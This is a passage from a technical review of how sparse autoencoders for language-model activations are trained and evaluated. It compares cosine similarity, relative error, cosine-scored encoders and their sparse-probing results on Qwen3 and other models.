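But e only limits how large the change can be. The actual change depends on φ, which c, ρ and e do not determine. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0, 0.1, 0), so that only the second coordinate affects the loss.

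| Reconstruction | c | ρ | e | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8.1, 3.92, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.44 | +0.39 |
| (8.1, 0, 3.92) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0 |
| (8.1, −3.92, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

The first three reconstructions have the same cosine similarity and relative error, but the first raises the loss, the second leaves it unchanged and the third lowers it. The fourth scores better than the second on both measures, yet it raises the loss.

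Averaging over tokens does not solve the problem. If the next tokens occur with the probabilities that the model gives them, the first-order changes average to zero, because making one token more likely makes others less likely. The average rise in loss then comes from the next term in the approximation, which is also the leading term of the KL divergence. With suitably chosen axes, it is

½ Σ sᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

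where sᵢ measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes along axis i. If s is 0.02 for the second coordinate and 0.0002 for the third, the first reconstruction in the table has a KL divergence of about 0.15 and the second about 0.0015. Their angles are still the same. Angle could rank these errors reliably only if the predictions were equally sensitive to every direction at right angles to x.

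*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a related result about reading information from a reconstruction. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features, while each preserves some target better than the other, so we cannot say which is better without knowing the target. For next-token prediction, the gradient and the sensitivities supply this information, but they depend on the layers that follow and cannot be computed from x and x̂ alone.

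## Building direction into training

An autoencoder trained on mean squared error improves its loss most by reconstructing activations with large norms well, whatever metric people later use to evaluate it. Researchers have tried to reduce this influence of norm by replacing the loss with an angular or relative one, scaling every activation to the same norm beforehand, or changing how the encoder scores features.

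The table compares their effects. "Equal" means that two tokens with the same cosine or relative error add the same amount to the loss.

| Training | Weight of a token | Loss determines the output's length | Longer activations raise feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | squared norm | yes | yes |
| Cosine loss | equal | no | yes |
| Relative squared error | equal | yes | yes |
| Squared error, unit-norm inputs | equal | yes, for the scaled vector | no |
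| Squared error, cosine-scored encoder | squared norm | yes | no, or less |

### A loss on the angle alone

A pure cosine loss is 1 − c. If u and v are unit vectors along x and x̂, its gradient with respect to x̂ is

−(u − cv) / ‖x̂‖

When the training loss is 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, the gradient with respect to x̂ is −(u − cv)/‖x̂‖, where u and v are the unit vectors along x and x̂. The inner product of u − cv with v is c − c = 0, so the gradient has no component along x̂, and the loss does not constrain the reconstruction's length. For the activation (10, 0), the reconstructions (9, 4.36) and (0.09, 0.0436) both have a loss of about 0.1, although the second is one hundredth as long as the first.

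Some applications don't use the length of a vector. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) compresses vectors that a recommender system compares by cosine to find similar items. Its autoencoder scales the input to norm 1, keeps 32 of 4,096 coefficients, has no decoder bias and trains only on cosine loss. In a live test with about 8.5 million users per variant, the compressed vectors raised the click-through rate by 3.44% over an older model, compared with 1.89% for another compression method of the same size and 4.86% for the uncompressed vectors, which take up twelve times as much space.

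The reconstruction's length matters in a language model, because later layers add their outputs to the reconstruction. If the autoencoder was trained on cosine alone, the experimenter has to set the length, for instance by rescaling x̂ to the norm of x. With that choice, the relative squared error is 2(1 − c), slightly more than at the best length.

### Relative losses and scaled inputs

The relative squared error e² is the ordinary squared error with each token weighted by 1/‖x‖². Suppose two activations have norms of 10 and 1,000, and each has a relative error of 0.5. Lowering the larger activation's relative error to 0.49 reduces the total squared error by 9,900, while reconstructing the smaller one perfectly reduces it by only 25. The same two improvements reduce the relative loss by 0.0099 and 0.25.

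Unlike the cosine loss, this loss depends on length. For a given direction, it is lowest at ρ = c. The weight 1/‖x‖² becomes very large for very short activations, so they can dominate training, just as they can dominate an average of e.

*FineScope* (2025) trains on the fraction of variance unexplained, which makes the loss comparable across layers. But this loss divides every token's error by the same batch total, so tokens with larger activation vectors still count most.

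*ScopeSAE* divides each token's squared error by that token's squared norm, but this has almost no effect because standardising the activations has already given the tokens equal weight. Before encoding, the method subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which makes every token's squared norm equal to the number of coordinates.

Scaling the inputs to unit length also changes the encoder's scores. The inner product of an encoder row w with x/‖x‖ is ‖w‖cos(x, w), so the activation's length no longer affects any feature's score. Gao and colleagues' autoencoders therefore combine a relative loss with something close to cosine scoring.

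*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scales each activation to norm √d, where d is its number of coordinates, and restores the original scale after decoding. Its autoencoders for an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one differ by about 3% in mean squared error on the original scale, but by about 12% in training loss on the scaled activations. The choice of scale changes the apparent gap between the two models, although the errors on the original scale also depend on the norms of each model's activations.

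### An encoder that scores by cosine

Naihin and Stambler leave the squared-error loss and the decoder as they are and change only the encoder's scores. The encoder first subtracts the decoder bias from the activation, which gives a centred activation y. It scales each row w to norm 1, takes the cosine between w and y, and computes

score = e^b ‖y‖^a cos(y, w) + β

where a, b and the feature's own bias β are learned numbers. Negative scores become zero. BatchTopK then keeps the highest scores across the whole batch, an average of 80 per token, and these become the coefficients that the decoder uses.

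With a = 0, the score depends only on the cosine. With a = 1, it is the usual inner product, apart from the constant e^b. The table gives the score of one feature on two tokens, with b and β set to zero.

| Norm of y | Cosine with w | Score, a = 0 | Score, a = 0.26 | Score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 100 |

With an inner product, a token whose activation vector has a large norm can score higher on a feature it hardly matches than a token with a smaller norm that matches the feature better. BatchTopK keeps only the highest scores across a batch, so it can keep the first token's score and drop the second's.

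### Why cosine alone fails

The simplest version has no scale factor, so the score is cos(y, w) + β. This version failed almost completely. The table shows results for layer 27 of Qwen3-8B after 5 million training tokens. Dead features are those that have stopped activating.

| Encoder | Variance explained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 0.009 | 97% |
| Cosine with a learned constant scale e^b | 0.449 | 76% |
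| Cosine, with length restored after decoding | 0.550–0.558 | 0% |

A cosine is at most 1 and each decoder column has norm 1, so 80 active features can produce a vector of length at most 80, not counting the biases, and a much shorter one if their columns point in different directions. The centred activations at this layer have a norm of about 407. Naihin and Stambler explain that this mismatch in scale dominated the error and left most features with almost no gradient.

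A score of 0.009 is weak evidence about direction, because a reconstruction pointing exactly along y but with a length of 1.8 would also account for only about 0.9% of the squared norm.

The variant that restores length adds up the weighted decoder columns to get a vector r, and returns

x̂ = ‖y‖ r/‖r‖ + decoder bias

The norm ratio, measured from the decoder bias, is now exactly 1 for every token. The squared error is therefore 2‖y‖²(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity, also measured from the bias. Training on squared error now maximizes cosine similarity, with tokens that have large ‖y‖ still counting most.

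At layer 18, after 500 million tokens, this variant explained 0.767 of the variance. If the decoder bias is close to the mean activation, the average cosine, weighted by squared norm, is 1 − 0.233/2, or about 0.88. Multiplying every restored vector by 0.88 would then raise the variance explained to about 0.78, because a vector with an imperfect direction gives the lowest squared error when it is shorter than full length.

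### The learned exponent

The recommended versions learn the exponent *a* instead of restoring the length. One uses a single *a* for all features, and its value settled at about 0.26 at layer 18. The other gives each feature its own exponent, with a mean of 0.08 and none above 0.5.

The exponent a started at zero and rose during training. At layer 27, its mean across features was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Yet Naihin and Stambler describe training as driving a towards zero and take this as evidence that magnitude is not a useful signal. Starting some runs at a = 1 would be a stronger test, but they leave a sweep of starting values to future work.

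An exponent of 0.26 also limits how well the autoencoder can reproduce length. Suppose two centred activations have the same direction, but one is ten times as long. The longer one's scores are only 10^0.26 ≈ 1.8 times as high. If the same features are active and we ignore the feature biases, its reconstruction is also 1.8 times as long, measured from the decoder bias. The length of at least one of the two reconstructions must therefore be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. BatchTopK can reduce the error by activating more features on the longer activation.

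### Equal reconstruction, unequal probing

The main comparison is between the standard autoencoder for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, which made some reconstructions 9.5 times too long, and cosine-scored autoencoders trained the same way. Naihin and Stambler tested the features by sparse probing. For each of eight text-classification datasets, they picked the feature that best predicts the label and measured the accuracy of a classifier that used only that feature. The KL and loss scores come from the substitution test, where a score of 1 means the predictions were unchanged. For probing and variance explained, the first three columns of results are averages over three training runs, and the last column is from one run.

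| | Standard | Single a | Per-feature a | Length restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| KL score | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Loss score | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Probing accuracy, one feature | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.783 |

Both versions with a learned exponent match the standard encoder on reconstruction and substitution but beat it by about 14 percentage points on probing. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 1.3 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

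The largest gains were in identifying languages (0.644 to 0.992 with per-feature exponents) and programming languages (0.515 to 0.813). Without those two datasets, the gain is still 9 points. With five features per classifier instead of one, the gain is also about 9 points.

The exception is sentiment in Amazon reviews, where accuracy fell from 0.915 with the standard encoder to 0.880 with per-feature exponents. Naihin and Stambler take the drop as a sign that magnitude carries information about sentiment. But the version with a single exponent scored 0.924, so cosine scoring does not always lower accuracy on this task.

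The exponents do not make individual features easier to explain. A language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 features from each autoencoder and used them to predict where the features would activate. It succeeded for 20.1% of features from the standard autoencoder, 21.3% from the one with a single exponent and 19.2% from the one with per-feature exponents.

### Would a relative loss have done the same?

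Naihin and Stambler also kept the standard encoder and weighted its squared error by 1/‖y‖ or 1/‖y‖². The second weighting gives the relative squared error measured from the decoder bias, so this is a direct test of a relative loss. Probe accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 with the first weighting and 0.536 with the second, compared with 0.648 for the cosine-scored encoder. Including probes with two and five features, reweighting closed between 1.9% and 6.8% of the gap between the standard and cosine-scored encoders.

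A further trial computed the squared error after normalisation, and the exponent a fell to −0.4. At that value, an activation ten times as long gets scores only 0.4 times as high. The result is a single line in Appendix H, although the main text refers to Appendix K. It is consistent with the idea that the encoder needs a positive a mainly to reproduce length, but that idea does not explain why a became negative. The paper reports no probing accuracy for this trial, so whether such a loss improves the features remains open.

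Swapping the scores of trained autoencoders was more informative. The weights stayed fixed and only the scoring rule changed.

| Trained with | Scored with | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| inner product | inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| inner product | cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| cosine | cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| cosine | inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Probing accuracy depends almost entirely on the rule used at test time, while reconstruction gets worse whenever that rule differs from the one used in training.

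Naihin and Stambler attribute the effect to which features are selected, but another of their experiments suggests that selection does not fully explain it. When each token keeps its own 80 highest-scoring features, the token's length multiplies all its scores equally, so it cannot change their order, apart from the biases. An inner-product encoder with rows of norm 1 then ranks features by cosine, yet it reached only 0.645, compared with 0.802 for the cosine-scored encoder. Many of its features were dead, but a variant that selects by absolute value had no dead features and still reached only 0.668, compared with 0.827.

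The size of the coefficients may explain part of the difference. Coefficients computed with an inner product grow with the length ‖y‖ of the token's activation vector, which makes them a noisier sign of a text's topic. An easy test would be to divide the standard autoencoder's coefficients by ‖y‖ before probing. If that removed most of the difference, users of existing autoencoders could get the benefit without retraining.

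The absolute accuracies also vary between experiments with apparently identical settings. At 50 million tokens, the standard encoder scores 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in three such experiments, a wider spread than the gap between encoders in any of them. The cosine-scored encoder scores higher each time, by 7 to 12 points, so the sign of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Other models and shifted norms

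The advantage was 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and averaged 5.3, 11.7 and 9.2 points on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. It disappeared in the deep layers of the three LayerNorm models, but their autoencoders had much less training, as the previous section explained.

Cosine scoring can also make reconstruction less robust to changes in activation length. When Naihin and Stambler multiplied activations by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, variance explained fell by 4.5–5.8% for the cosine-scored encoder and 1.8–3.4% for the standard one. The decoder still has to reproduce an activation's length even if features are selected without using it.

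### What equal scores can hide

The 14-point gap in probing is an example of why Karvonen and colleagues consider reconstruction accuracy insufficient for judging an autoencoder.

To compare the dictionaries, Naihin and Stambler matched features that had similar decoder directions and activated on the same tokens. Only 13% of the standard autoencoder's active features had a match in the cosine-scored one. When probing was limited to matched features, the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. They conclude that the standard encoder never learns most of the useful features.

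That conclusion is weakened by the swapped scores, because the standard autoencoder's weights, when scored by cosine, gave nearly the same accuracy as the cosine-scored autoencoder's weights. The matching rule also depends on the scores, because they determine where a feature activates. Matching by direction alone found a match for 31% of a sample of 1,000 features.

Even two runs of the same design can differ this much. According to Delisle and Tan, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B with different random starting points. For Pythia-160M, it also found that features matched less closely in larger dictionaries and more closely after longer training. Delisle and Tan also report that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the spaces spanned by groups of features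 recur much more reliably than single features. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence about cosine scoring unless it is compared with the overlap between two standard runs.

Delisle and Tan give a clearer example of autoencoders that reconstruct almost equally well but learn different features. They added a small penalty on the size of the coefficients to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2. The unexplained variance outside the first principal component barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387. But the share of the top 50 features, ranked by how much removing them raised the model's loss, that recurred in another training run rose from 6% to 95%.

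Average cosine or relative error might have shown a difference between the standard and cosine-scored autoencoders, but Naihin and Stambler report neither measure. The two kinds tied in variance explained but could still differ on these per-token measures, particularly since their scores were nearly equal on three quarters of the tokens and far apart on the quarter with the largest norms.
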